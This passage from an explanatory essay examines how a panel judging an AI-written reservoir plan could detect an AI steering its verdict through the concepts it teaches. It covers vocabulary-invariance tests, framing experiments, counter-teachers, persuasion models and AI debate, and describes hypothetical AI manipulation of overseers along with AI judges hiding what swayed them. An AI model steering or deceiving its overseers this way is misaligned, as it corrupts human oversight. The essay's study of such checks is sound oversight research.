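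John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Byrnes that there probably is a natural concept of non-manipulation. He expects a general intelligence to solve problems by dividing them into smaller ones and handing these to different parts of itself. If those parts could rewrite one another's goals, the system would stop working, so it must have some way to prevent this. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't show how it would do so. Byrnes answers that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one.

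Byrnes wants a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a very capable AI's motives. The panel can find out whether its verdict depends on the vocabulary without defining manipulation, but his argument implies that such dependence does not prove wrongdoing. Druckman raises a similar problem about politicians. To say that they manipulated voters, one has to know what the voters would have preferred in other circumstances, which are often ill-defined.

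Steering also depends on why the teacher chose its concepts, and a changed verdict is only indirect evidence of that. It can raise or lower the probability that steering occurred, and how much depends on how often verdicts change for other reasons.

### How much a changed verdict should count

Suppose the panel starts with a 20% estimate that the AI steered its verdict. If the AI did, the verdict has a 40% chance of surviving a second judgment in another vocabulary. If it didn't, the chance is 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the reasoning works. Among 1,000 such verdicts, one would expect:

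| | Steered | Not steered | Total | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict survives | 80 | 640 | 720 | 11% |
| Verdict changes | 120 | 160 | 280 | 43% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers:

Pr(steered | survives) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

Pr(steered | changes) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

When a verdict changes, the panel's estimate of the probability that it was steered more than doubles but stays below one half. This is because most verdicts are unsteered, and the fifth of them that change outnumber the steered verdicts that change. The estimate falls by roughly half if the verdict survives, which still leaves it well above zero.

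A verdict can change without steering, either because the new vocabulary brings in a relevant fact or a different value, or for no good reason. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), AI judges changed 6% to 9% of their safety verdicts when researchers only moved the exceptions to another place in the written policy. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends comparing such changes with how often a judge disagrees with itself when asked the same question twice. A river panel could do this by judging the plan again in the original vocabulary. If one verdict in ten changes on the repeat, the panel shouldn't attribute that much change to the new concepts.

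The test works only if steered and unsteered verdicts survive at different rates. If steered verdicts survive 80% of the time, as unsteered ones do, the estimate stays at 20% whether or not the verdict survives. A teacher that can predict which other vocabularies the panel will use may be able to make steered verdicts survive that often.

The difference can also shrink because sound verdicts change more often when a plan's merits depend on a new concept that the other vocabularies lack. Suppose 50% of unsteered verdicts survive, and 40% of steered ones do. A surviving verdict then lowers the estimated probability of steering from 20% to 17%, and a changed verdict raises it to only 23%. The panel would learn more from a second vocabulary that differs from the AI's but can still express what is good about the plan.

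## How would the same plan be judged in several independent vocabularies?

No single second vocabulary is likely to be ideal, since every group of experts overlooks something and most have something at stake. The river authority can instead collect several vocabularies and give each one to different people:

1. Choose groups whose training and interests differ from the teacher's and from one another's.
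2. Before a group sees the plan, have it write down the distinctions it would use to judge a plan of this kind, and which outcomes it would count as good or bad.
3. Have someone other than the teacher describe the plan in each vocabulary.
4. Divide new learners at random into sets and teach each set one vocabulary. One set learns the teacher's.
5. Ask every learner for a verdict, a score and reasons before the learners talk to one another.
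6. Trace each disagreement to the concept or fact behind it.

Writing the vocabularies before the plan guards against the trick in the entrepreneur example, where the persuader chose his interpretation after seeing the record. An opponent of the reservoir plan could do the same by picking concepts that make it look bad. But a vocabulary written before the plan may have no word for what is new in it. The person redescribing the plan can add a term if they mark it as an addition, so that the authority can compare verdicts with and without it.

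That person also has to work from the plan itself. The AI's briefing gives a single total for wasted release, which combines the water that refilled wells with the water that ran out to sea, and rewording the briefing can't separate them. The redescriber needs the full release schedule and a way to predict where the water goes, preferably a river model that the AI didn't build. The learners have to be new because people may keep thinking in the first concepts they learned.

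### Three vocabularies for the reservoir

Suppose the authority asks hydrologists, downstream farmers and water lawyers for their vocabularies, and gives each one to nine learners. The results might look like this:

| Vocabulary | Main distinctions | Water that refills wells | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | Guaranteed yield, wasted release | A loss to prevent | 8 of 9 |
| Hydrologists' | Water in the reservoir, the river and the ground | Storage underground | 6 of 9 |
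| Farmers' | Depth of wells, cost of pumping, water at planting time | Next year's supply | 2 of 9 |
| Lawyers' | Who has a right to the water, who loses by a change | Water that may belong to someone else | 3 of 9 |

With so few learners, the gap between eight approvals and six could easily be chance, but the gap between eight and two probably isn't. To find out which concept causes the larger gap, and so which one to argue about, the authority could teach nine more people the AI's vocabulary plus one distinction from the farmers', between water that refills wells and water that reaches the sea. If approvals fall to about two, that distinction explains most of the gap. If they barely change, the authority can test the cost of pumping next.

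The reasons matter even when the verdicts agree. Suppose the learners with the hydrologists' vocabulary approve because they expect wet years to refill the wells, while the few who approve with the lawyers' vocabulary expect the authority to pay for deeper wells. These predictions conflict, because nobody will need deeper wells if the existing ones refill, so the approvals support each other less than their number suggests.

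How the plan is judged also depends heavily on whom the authority asks within each profession. A hydrologist who studies groundwater probably has a term for sinking ground, but one who forecasts floods may not. None of the three groups has much reason to mention fish.

### What makes vocabularies independent

Groups with different job titles don't necessarily have independent vocabularies. All three groups may rely on the authority's river gauges. The lawyers may have learned their hydrology from the hydrologists, and the farmers may have read about the AI's "wasted release" in the local newspaper. Agreement is harmless when the groups agree because the plan is good, but groups with a common source tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

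A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of vocabularies and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The effective number is how many independent scores would give an equally accurate average. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each group's score has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* scores has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

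Suppose each of the three groups scores the plan out of 100 with a typical error of 10 points. Half of the error variance comes from the gauges they all use and half is specific to each group, so *r* is 0.5. The effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. The average score has a typical error of 8.2 points, compared with 5.8 if the groups were independent.

Adding seven more groups that use the same gauges raises the effective number only to 1.8, and adding more can never bring it to 2, because the limit is 1/*r*. If the farmers instead measure their own wells, about as accurately as the gauges measure the river, and their errors no longer correlate with anyone else's, only one of the three pairs still shares a source. The average correlation then falls to 0.17 and the effective number rises to 2.25, so giving one group its own data raises it more than adding seven groups that share the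 gauges.

If the authority has enough past plans, it could estimate *r* by checking how often the groups misjudged the same ones. The formula applies to scores, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts.

### How categories change people's judgments

The experiments below tested narrower questions, such as whether people's answers change when only the categories change. None of them ran this whole protocol on an AI plan.

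Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probability estimates lean towards an even split among whatever categories they see. Fox and Clemen think people start by giving each of *n* categories a probability of 1/*n* and then adjust too little. The estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, an effect called partition dependence.

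*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment by Fox and Clemen in which members of a professional society for decision analysis estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw five ranges, only the last of which was above 1,000, and their median probability for more than 1,000 members was 12%. The other half saw five ranges, four of which were above 1,000, and their probabilities for those four added up to 27%.

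The effect was larger when people knew less. Fox and Clemen asked business students for the probability that two stock indexes would end the year at 4,000 or below. Some students saw this range as one of four categories, while others saw it divided into three of the four.

| Index | Median self-rated knowledge (0–10) | One category | Three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 7 | 25% | 50% |
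| Jakarta Stock Index | 0 | 25% | 75% |

For the Jakarta index, the median answers were exactly an even split. People learning about a reservoir from an AI are probably more like the students who judged Jakarta than those who judged the NASDAQ.

Telling people that the categories are arbitrary may not solve the problem. In another experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, people divided financial aid among students from families with different incomes. The instructions said that the income ranges were arbitrary and that people could give any range 0% or 100% of the aid. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when five of the six ranges covered them, but 48% when only one did.

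It is less clear that categories change people's choices. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, 23% of people chose a risky bet when its wording suggested two possible outcomes, compared with 11% when it suggested many. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated that experiment and several others from the same article with 603 Americans. They again found most of the effects on probability estimates, though weaker, but found no consistent support for the effect on bets. A verdict on a plan is a choice, so the categories used to describe the plan may affect the verdict less than they affect the predictions behind it.

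Categories also change how much people care about something. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked business students to weight what mattered to them in a future job. One group gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Another group saw it split into two items, the stability of the firm and the security of their own position, and gave them 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 in total. The pattern held across several ways of measuring weights, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole jobs. But in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), splitting an item lowered its weight in some cases and raised it in others.

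An AI could exploit this by teaching the panel three concepts for the water its plan saves and only one, "local effects", for everything the plan damages. The authority can check for this fairly easily by merging the three concepts into one for some learners, or by splitting "local effects" into wells, harvests and ground level for others, without telling anyone a new fact about how large these effects are. However, a split can also remind learners of something they had forgotten, which complicates the check.

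### Judging in a foreign language

Translating the whole question changes its wording more completely. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that people who read a dilemma in a foreign language were substantially more willing to sacrifice one man to save five than people who read it in their own. The researchers suggest that a foreign language weakens the emotional response.

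Later work makes the effect look smaller and narrower. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was 0.32 for dilemmas in which the person does the harm directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. There was no reliable effect for dilemmas in which the person does the harm indirectly, such as pulling a lever to divert the trolley, or for everyday moral judgments. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* notes that results are inconsistent even for the footbridge dilemma, and the review *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the effect there very small.

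The explanation is also in doubt. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that using a foreign language dulled emotions in both the footbridge and lever versions but changed judgments only in the footbridge version. They suggest that people using a foreign language have less access to the social and moral norms they know.

None of this involved learning new concepts, but it suggests that learners might judge a plan differently in the AI's terms simply because those terms are new to them. "Wasted release" may not call to mind what people normally think about taking a neighbour's water. In a separate meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same*, Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022) found that people who were more fluent in the foreign language were less likely to choose the sacrifice. So the authority should train all the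 learners until they are about equally fluent in their vocabularies, and test this before asking for verdicts.

For dilemmas without direct contact, Zhu and colleagues also found a difference of 0.27 standard deviations when people answered on a scale, but none when they answered yes or no. A change of vocabulary may likewise shift learners' opinions without moving many learners from approval to rejection, so it helps to ask for a score as well as a verdict.

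### Disagreement without a persuader

People working independently can reach different conclusions even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams had made different but defensible decisions about the analysis, and had adjusted for 21 different combinations of factors.

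Choosing which factors to adjust for is a little like choosing a vocabulary, since both determine which differences count. But the teams chose their own methods, whereas the learners on the river are given their concepts. The study is mainly a warning about interpreting disagreement. If the hydrologists' and lawyers' vocabularies lead to different verdicts, the authority should first find out how much two sets of learners disagree when both use the hydrologists' vocabulary. The study also shows how little a single panel reveals, since anyone who had hired just one of the 29 teams would have received a clear answer and no sign that another competent team would have contradicted it.

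### When a concept can be translated

The protocol assumes that someone can express the AI's plan in other people's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions that guarantee this is possible for one kind of concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents".

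Suppose the observations are the water levels in the valley's northern wells, *X*₁, and its southern wells, *X*₂. Each agent's latent Λ has to account for everything the two have in common. Once you know Λ, the northern wells tell you nothing more about the southern ones:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent is "natural" if she could also work out its value from either set of wells alone:

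Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The general groundwater level might roughly meet both conditions. Either set of wells shows it, and any remaining variation is local.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whatever Bob's latent is, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, both sets of wells carry the same information about it. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two sets share, so it must contain that information too. Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob could use the northern record itself, *X*₁, as his latent, which trivially satisfies the first equation. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if *X*₁ alone determines it, and the same argument applies to *X*₂. The result holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

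This is encouraging for a concept like groundwater, because farmers whose own ideas fully explain how their wells behave already have the information needed to express the concept, even if they have never used the word. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that different people's concepts seem to match well in practice, since babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples.

However, the guarantee requires both agents to make the same predictions, and an AI is worth consulting largely because it can predict things that people can't. The theorem is therefore least likely to cover concepts like the one behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent. Even when a translation exists, it may be too complicated for a learner to follow. The theorem also covers only concepts that explain observations, not value judgments such as whether water is wasted.

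The second equation suggests a way to check a suspicious concept. In the earlier example, the AI used a "settling-in period" to explain why well levels fell for two years and then held steady. If the ground really changed after two years, other evidence, such as the flow of nearby springs, should show the change on its own. If the AI simply ended the period where the well levels stopped falling, the springs probably won't show a change at the same time. A concept that fails this check could still be useful, but the AI should have to explain why only one set of records supports it.

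### Could AI systems redescribe the plan or judge it?

Redescribing a complicated release schedule three times is a lot of work, and finding enough learners takes time. AI systems could do both jobs quickly and with little effort, but recent experiments suggest they would distort the results.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave a text to a language model and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI. They repeated this 100 times, each time passing the output to a fresh copy of the same model. One text presented three views on how organizations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three views (0.91) survived. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Later versions also tended to present a neutral framework of factors to consider instead of views that people hold.

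A redescriber would handle the plan only once or twice, with instructions to keep everything, so the losses should be much smaller. But most of the loss came early. In a news article that went through the same process, half of the hedged statements were lost in a single step. A warning that a well "may" run dry could become a prediction that it will, or disappear.

Weaker arguments also lost more of their content when they appeared beside stronger ones. An environmental argument for building apartments kept 34% of its content when it was passed on alone, but 14% when it shared a text with three other arguments. An AI that describes the reservoir plan in all three vocabularies at once might therefore drop the farmers' smaller concerns. It would be safer to give it one vocabulary at a time and have the farmers check the result. How well the text reads isn't a reliable check, because Ghafouri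 and Ferrara's human participants rated the passed-on versions as more credible and polished, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

Using AI systems in place of learners seems riskier. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models make decisions about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and personal obligations. They then rewrote each scenario to favour the values behind the option the model had rejected. Three small models changed 36% to 47% of their decisions, and the researchers report a similar pattern in larger ones. Existing methods for reducing sensitivity to framing made the problem worse, but the researchers' new method reduced it.

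Some of these rewrites may have changed more than the framing. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. But the same models changed 18% to 22% of their decisions after a plain paraphrase. If AI learners reversed one verdict in five because of paraphrasing alone, the authority would struggle to isolate the effect of a new vocabulary.

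AI judges can also respond to information unrelated to the plan. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether other models' answers were safe. In the most extreme case, one judge flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe, but only 23.3% of the same answers when it was told that high scores would lead to the other model's release. The judge never mentioned this information in its written reasoning. An AI learner should therefore not know how its verdict will affect the AI that wrote the plan.

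Models from several companies may not be very independent either. *SharedSAE* (2026) looked for internal features shared by four language models. For 88 of 90 such features, a single description fitted all four models. This doesn't show that the models make the same mistakes, because the method was designed to find shared features and the models may use them differently when they make predictions. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

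An AI redescription is easier to trust than an AI verdict, because the farmers can read a description in their own terms and correct it. The only way to check whether an AI learner's verdict matches what people would decide is to ask people. The authority could still use AI learners to try out dozens of vocabularies, repeating each one several times to measure how much the verdict varies by chance. It could then give human learners the vocabularies that changed the verdict most. It should also give them a few that didn't change it, in case the AI learners missed something.

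## Does hearing a rival framing undo the first one?

A counter-teacher is a person or another AI rewarded for overturning the verdict. Unlike the hydrologists, farmers and lawyers who supply vocabularies for an invariance test, it has a particular reason to attack the AI's plan. The river authority should hire the counter-teacher, because a critic who depends on the AI's developer for future work might prefer to lose. The counter-teacher needs the full release schedule, a river model and enough time to teach the panel.

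It must also be free to propose its own vocabulary. Suppose the AI's briefing says that the plan cuts wasted release from 50 to 30 million cubic metres a year. A critic who can only dispute claims in the AI's terms has to concede this, since the figures are right by the AI's definition. At best it could argue that the saving is really 19 million and not 20, which would encourage the panel to keep using the measure. A critic with its own vocabulary can instead divide the category, calling water that soaks down to the wells "recharge" and water that reaches the sea "outflow":

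| Million cubic metres a year | Current schedule | AI's plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 20 | 6 | −14 |
| Outflow | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Wasted release (the AI's total) | 50 | 30 | −20 |

None of this contradicts the briefing, but the panel can now see that most of the saving comes out of the wells. A counter-teacher who knew some geology would also explain what happens to the clay.

The counter-teacher is also trying to win. It could call the same 14 million "water taken from farmers", which assumes that the farmers own it. And if its reward depends only on the verdict, it has as much reason to attack a good plan as a bad one. The panel would then hear two slanted lessons, which isn't obviously better than hearing one.

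### What happens when people hear both sides

In many early framing experiments, each person saw only one frame. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault also showed some people two opposing frames together. They found that the frames cancelled each other out, and that people tended to take the side that matched the values they already held.

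In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) found that competition between frames changed their effects but did not remove them. They asked people about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and varied which frames people saw, how strong the frames were and how often they appeared. A strong frame is one that people find compelling, such as the argument that limits on growth protect open space. Strength mattered more than repetition, and showing a weak frame against a strong one could push people further towards the strong one.

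So for the river authority, a poor counter-teacher may be worse than none. If the panel hears a weak objection to the plan, it may conclude that no better one exists. The authority could reduce this risk by testing several counter-lessons on people outside the panel and using the most convincing one.

Whether a rival framing undoes the first also depends on when people hear it. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. *Counterframing Effects* (2013), by the same researchers, found that whether a later frame succeeds depends on whether people already hold strong opinions.

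This exception is worrying for the panel, because learning a vocabulary well enough to apply it to a release schedule takes a lot of careful thought. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) reports an experiment on health care policy in which people who could choose what to read after seeing the first frame kept the opinion they had formed from it and rejected later frames. Panel members who spend a week looking up "guaranteed yield" before they meet the counter-teacher may do the same.

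The first frame may also last longer if it describes a loss. Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2014), in *Sticky Prospects*, found that switching a description from losses to gains changed people's preferences less than switching it from gains to losses. People also took longer to solve arithmetic problems that required turning losses into gains than the reverse. The counter-teacher has to make this harder switch, because "wasted release" describes the water as a loss and the counter-teacher wants the panel to see some of it as a gain for the wells.

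The simplest precaution is to teach both framings close together and have half the learners hear the rival framing first. If the two halves reach different verdicts on the plan, the order probably influenced at least one of them.

These experiments mostly used short messages about issues people could already discuss without help. When the frames cancelled out, people could fall back on their own views about free speech or public safety. But the river panel had no view of the release schedule before the AI explained it. If the two framings cancel out, the panel may fall back on its earlier assumptions about reservoirs, which could be wrong.

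### When a rival can produce new evidence

Economic theory gives more reason for optimism about competition when rivals can produce evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) study persuaders who choose what to investigate and must let the listener see the results. The listener knows how each investigation works and updates by Bayes' rule.

To see how this works, suppose there is a 30% chance that wet years will refill the wells under the AI's plan. The panel approves the plan if it thinks this chance is at least 50%, so without further evidence it would say no. The AI wants approval and can design one study. Its best design reports "the wells will refill" every time that is true, and also in three sevenths of the cases where it is false. The favourable report then appears with probability

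0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and is correct half the time. A panel that understands the design perfectly will still approve the plan 60% of the time, twice as often as it should.

A counter-teacher who wants a rejection could commission a study too. After a favourable report the panel's estimate is exactly 50%, so a slight drop is enough to make it reject the plan. The counter-teacher can design a test that lowers the estimate to 49% about 98% of the time and otherwise proves that the wells will refill. Nearly all the approvals then become rejections. But at 49%, the AI would gain from commissioning another study. One side or the other always wants more evidence until the panel knows for certain whether the wells will refill. The panel's verdict is then always correct, and it approves the plan 30% of the time.

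The general reason is that each persuader can add to what the listener learns but can't take anything away, so an outcome is stable only if no persuader would prefer the listener to know more. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that adding persuaders, or making their interests more opposed, never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. But they warn that the listener can still end up worse off, because competition can lead persuaders to reveal different information that is neither more nor less than before.

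The assumptions are demanding: studies cost nothing, any study is possible, and everyone knows the full list of possibilities from the start. The last assumption excludes cases where a possibility is missing from the list. If nobody has thought to include sinking ground, the panel will learn nothing about it from even a perfect investigation of the wells.

### When a rival can only offer another interpretation

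Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach a much bleaker conclusion about persuaders who argue over fixed facts. A persuader's story has to fit the facts better than people's own view does. If he has a rival, it also has to fit them better than the rival's story, which pushes both persuaders towards stories in which the facts were bound to happen.

The saver from the earlier example, who thinks 20% of funds are good, shows how the contest runs. Suppose that his own view of how returns depend on quality is correct, and that a broker who wants him to buy and a rival who doesn't take turns offering him stories:

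| Story | High returns among good funds | High returns among bad funds | Probability of last year's returns | Saver's belief that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own view | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| Broker's first | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| Rival's first | 50% | 100% | 90% | 11% |
| Broker's second | 100% | 90% | 92% | 22% |
| Rival's second | 90% | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| End of the contest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

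Each new story fits better than the last and leaves less room to move the saver's belief. The last story is that every fund, good or bad, had high returns last year. No story can fit better than this one, but it implies that the returns are no evidence about this fund, so the saver goes back to the 20% he started with.

The broker alone had overstated the chance by 14 percentage points, and after the contest the saver understates it by 23. He still makes the right decision, since he buys only if he thinks the chance is above 50%. If his own view had put the chance at 60%, he would have wrongly decided against buying after the contest. The investor judging the entrepreneur also ends up with too low an estimate when the persuaders are opposed. She returns to the 50% she believed before she saw any record, although the record justifies 57%.

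Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this effect could explain why beliefs about subjects such as climate change seem so persistent even though a single persuasive conversation can change someone's mind. It may also be one reason opposing frames cancel in experiments. If so, cancelling is a bad sign, because the listener has stopped learning from the evidence. The effect is weaker when people refuse to consider some of the stories, and it doesn't apply to facts that have only one interpretation.

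A rival who wants the investor to be right is at a disadvantage if limited to the truth. Suppose the rival offers her the true interpretation of the entrepreneur's record. If she will consider any story, a persuader can still raise her estimate to 99%. But if the rival may tell an untrue story that leads to the correct estimate of 57%, the rival can choose one that fits the record 29 times better than the truth does, and the persuader then can't raise her estimate above 76%. Similarly, a hydrologist who admits that some of the variation in the wells is noise may be less persuasive than an AI that offers an explanation for every dip.

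People can also misjudge which interpretation fits the evidence best. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a study of motivated reasoning, examines how wanting a conclusion to be true can distort how well each interpretation seems to fit, enough to reverse which one a person chooses. A panel member whose town badly needs the 12% may find the counter-teacher's account weaker than it is.

### Why good data may not rescue the panel

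*Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) shows that combining the two approaches, with an honest researcher supplying the evidence and the interested parties arguing about it, can go wrong. In the model, the researcher designs the study and describes it truthfully, but a biased narrator may claim that the data arose in some other way. The listener can't tell who is right and picks the account that fits the data better.

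In his main example, a politician always wants a voter to support an immigration policy. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 40% chance that the policy would work, and supports it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. A perfectly informative study produces unfavourable data whenever the policy would fail, which happens 60% of the time. The politician then tells her that such data always appear when the policy works, and two thirds of the time when it doesn't. His story gives the data a probability of

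0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

which beats the researcher's 0.6, and it leaves the voter at exactly 50%. She supports the policy whatever the data show and is right only 40% of the time. With no study at all, she would have opposed it and been right 60% of the time.

The researcher does better with a less informative study, one that also gives unfavourable results half the time when the policy would work. Unfavourable data then have a probability of 0.8 under the true account too. This removes the politician's advantage, and the voter decides correctly 80% of the time.

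The problem arises because the voter gives the researcher's description of the study no more credit than the politician's, and Jain finds that the narrator becomes more persuasive as trust in the researcher falls. The river authority can try to raise that trust directly instead of making its studies deliberately worse, which would be strange. For instance, it can have both teachers agree on how to measure the wells before anyone takes a measurement. A teacher who has accepted the method in front of the panel will find it harder to claim later that the readings arose some other way.

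Jain finds that making the teachers write down their interpretations before they see the data makes no difference if each teacher may submit several, because a teacher can prepare one for each possible result. For this safeguard to work, the authority would have to limit each teacher to a single interpretation that covers every result.

### Why a false cause is hard to dislodge

The last broker to speak has the advantage, since that broker can always find a better-fitting story until the contest ends. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's model of causal claims, speaking first can be an advantage. In their example, a business school needs to mention only job experience to convince an employee that an MBA raises earnings. Her employer knows that the degree adds nothing and tries to correct her.

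The employer first tells her that ability affects both who takes an MBA and who earns well. She checks the data and agrees. But among people of equal ability, those with an MBA still earn more, because social skills also affect both MBA enrollment and earnings. She concludes that ability and the MBA both affect earnings. The remaining relationship disappears only after the employer has named every common cause. If he misses one, she still has good reason to believe the school.

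A causal claim is harder to refute than a general claim such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. The listener needs some explanation for the correlation, and the false cause remains a possible explanation until the true causes account for all of it. Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that it can even be easier to convince someone that a cause runs in the opposite direction than that there is no causal link.

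The same thing could happen with the harvests in the valley, which are better in years when the dam holds back more water. Suppose there are *k* hidden causes, such as rainy springs and cool summers, and each contributes equally to both the water held back and the harvest. Suppose also that each of these two quantities varies by the same amount again for unrelated reasons of its own. The correlation between them is then

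*k* / (*k* + 1)

With two hidden causes, the correlation is 0.67. Accounting for rainy springs lowers it only to 0.50, and accounting for cool summers as well lowers it to zero. With ten hidden causes, the correlation starts at 0.91, and the panel would still see a correlation of 0.50 after a counter-teacher identified nine of them.

A counter-teacher should therefore ask for an experiment when it can, rather than list causes. If the authority varied its releases at random for a few seasons, the amount of water held back would no longer depend on the weather or any other common cause, including those nobody has thought of.

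The asymmetry also affects which arguments a counter-teacher will choose. A counter-teacher may need a long list of common causes to show that one of the plan's supposed benefits is false, but only one or two well-chosen variables to establish a harm. This is useful when the harm is real, as with the sinking ground. But a counter-teacher who only wants to win could blame the dam the same way for something it doesn't cause, if hidden common causes produce a correlation. The panel should ask the counter-teacher for the same experiment it would ask of the AI.

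### Choosing and paying a counter-teacher

These theories reach different conclusions because the rivals in them have different powers. Competition helps most when a rival can add evidence whose origin the listener understands. It helps least when the facts are fixed and rivals can only reinterpret them, or when a rival has to remove a belief by finding every alternative explanation. So the authority should give the counter-teacher a budget for measurements as well as time to talk. Measuring how far the wells fall after a dry month will help more than inventing a better name for wasted release, though the panel may need the new name before it sees why the measurement matters.

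In practice, gathering evidence costs money, which is a reason to hire someone with a stake in the result. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 paper by Dewatripont and Tirole, which found that two advocates with opposed interests do better than one unbiased investigator when information is costly to gather. An investigator who earns more for evidence that changes the decision has little reason to keep looking for facts that would cancel what she has already found. Two advocates don't have this problem, because each looks only for evidence that supports one side.

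A reward for winning needs a penalty to go with it. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, model two sources with opposite biases who both know the truth and can misreport it at a cost. If the truth is θ, a source that gains *u* from the decision will not go beyond the report *r* at which

*u* = *k* × *C*(*r*, θ)

where *C* grows with the distance between the report and the truth, and *k* sets how heavy the penalty is. For example, if a favourable verdict is worth $100,000 to the counter-teacher and each centimetre of exaggeration about the wells costs it $10,000, it will exaggerate by at most 10 centimetres. Doubling the penalty halves this.

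Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding the second source improves the listener's decisions when that source has enough to lose by misreporting. It then stops distorting its own reports, and its presence still restrains the first source. But a sufficiently sceptical listener can get nearly the whole truth from one source and do better without the second.

The penalty in this model applies to false reports, but either teacher can steer the panel without making one. The authority would have to extend the penalty to misleading concepts, for example by withholding part of the fee if "recharge" turns out not to predict water levels in the wells. If the panel rejects the plan, nobody will see how it would have affected the wells, so the fee should depend on something the authority can measure under the current schedule, such as how much of this year's release reaches the wells.

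Both teachers should also address the whole panel at once. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare the saver with an optimist who thinks that 40% of funds are good and that last year's returns mean nothing. A broker who can speak to each in private can get both to buy by telling them different stories. He can't do this in public, because any story that persuades the optimist to buy leaves the saver at 38% or less, and publishing several stories at once doesn't help. People who start from different assumptions are harder to mislead together, which is a reason to put a farmer and a hydrologist on the same panel and to forbid private briefings. An AI that tutors each member separately, adjusting its lessons to what that person already believes, has the same advantage as a broker who speaks to each client in private.

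## What do experiments with debating AI systems show?

Of the methods researchers have tested, AI debate is the closest to a counter-teacher. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie.

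A debate can narrow a large question to a small one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one AI that writes a long program and another that looks for flaws in it. The critic objects to one function, the author defends it step by step, and the critic disputes a single step. They end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

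Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The river panel is in much the same position as that judge if it hears only from the AI that wrote the plan.

### Do people judge better after a debate?

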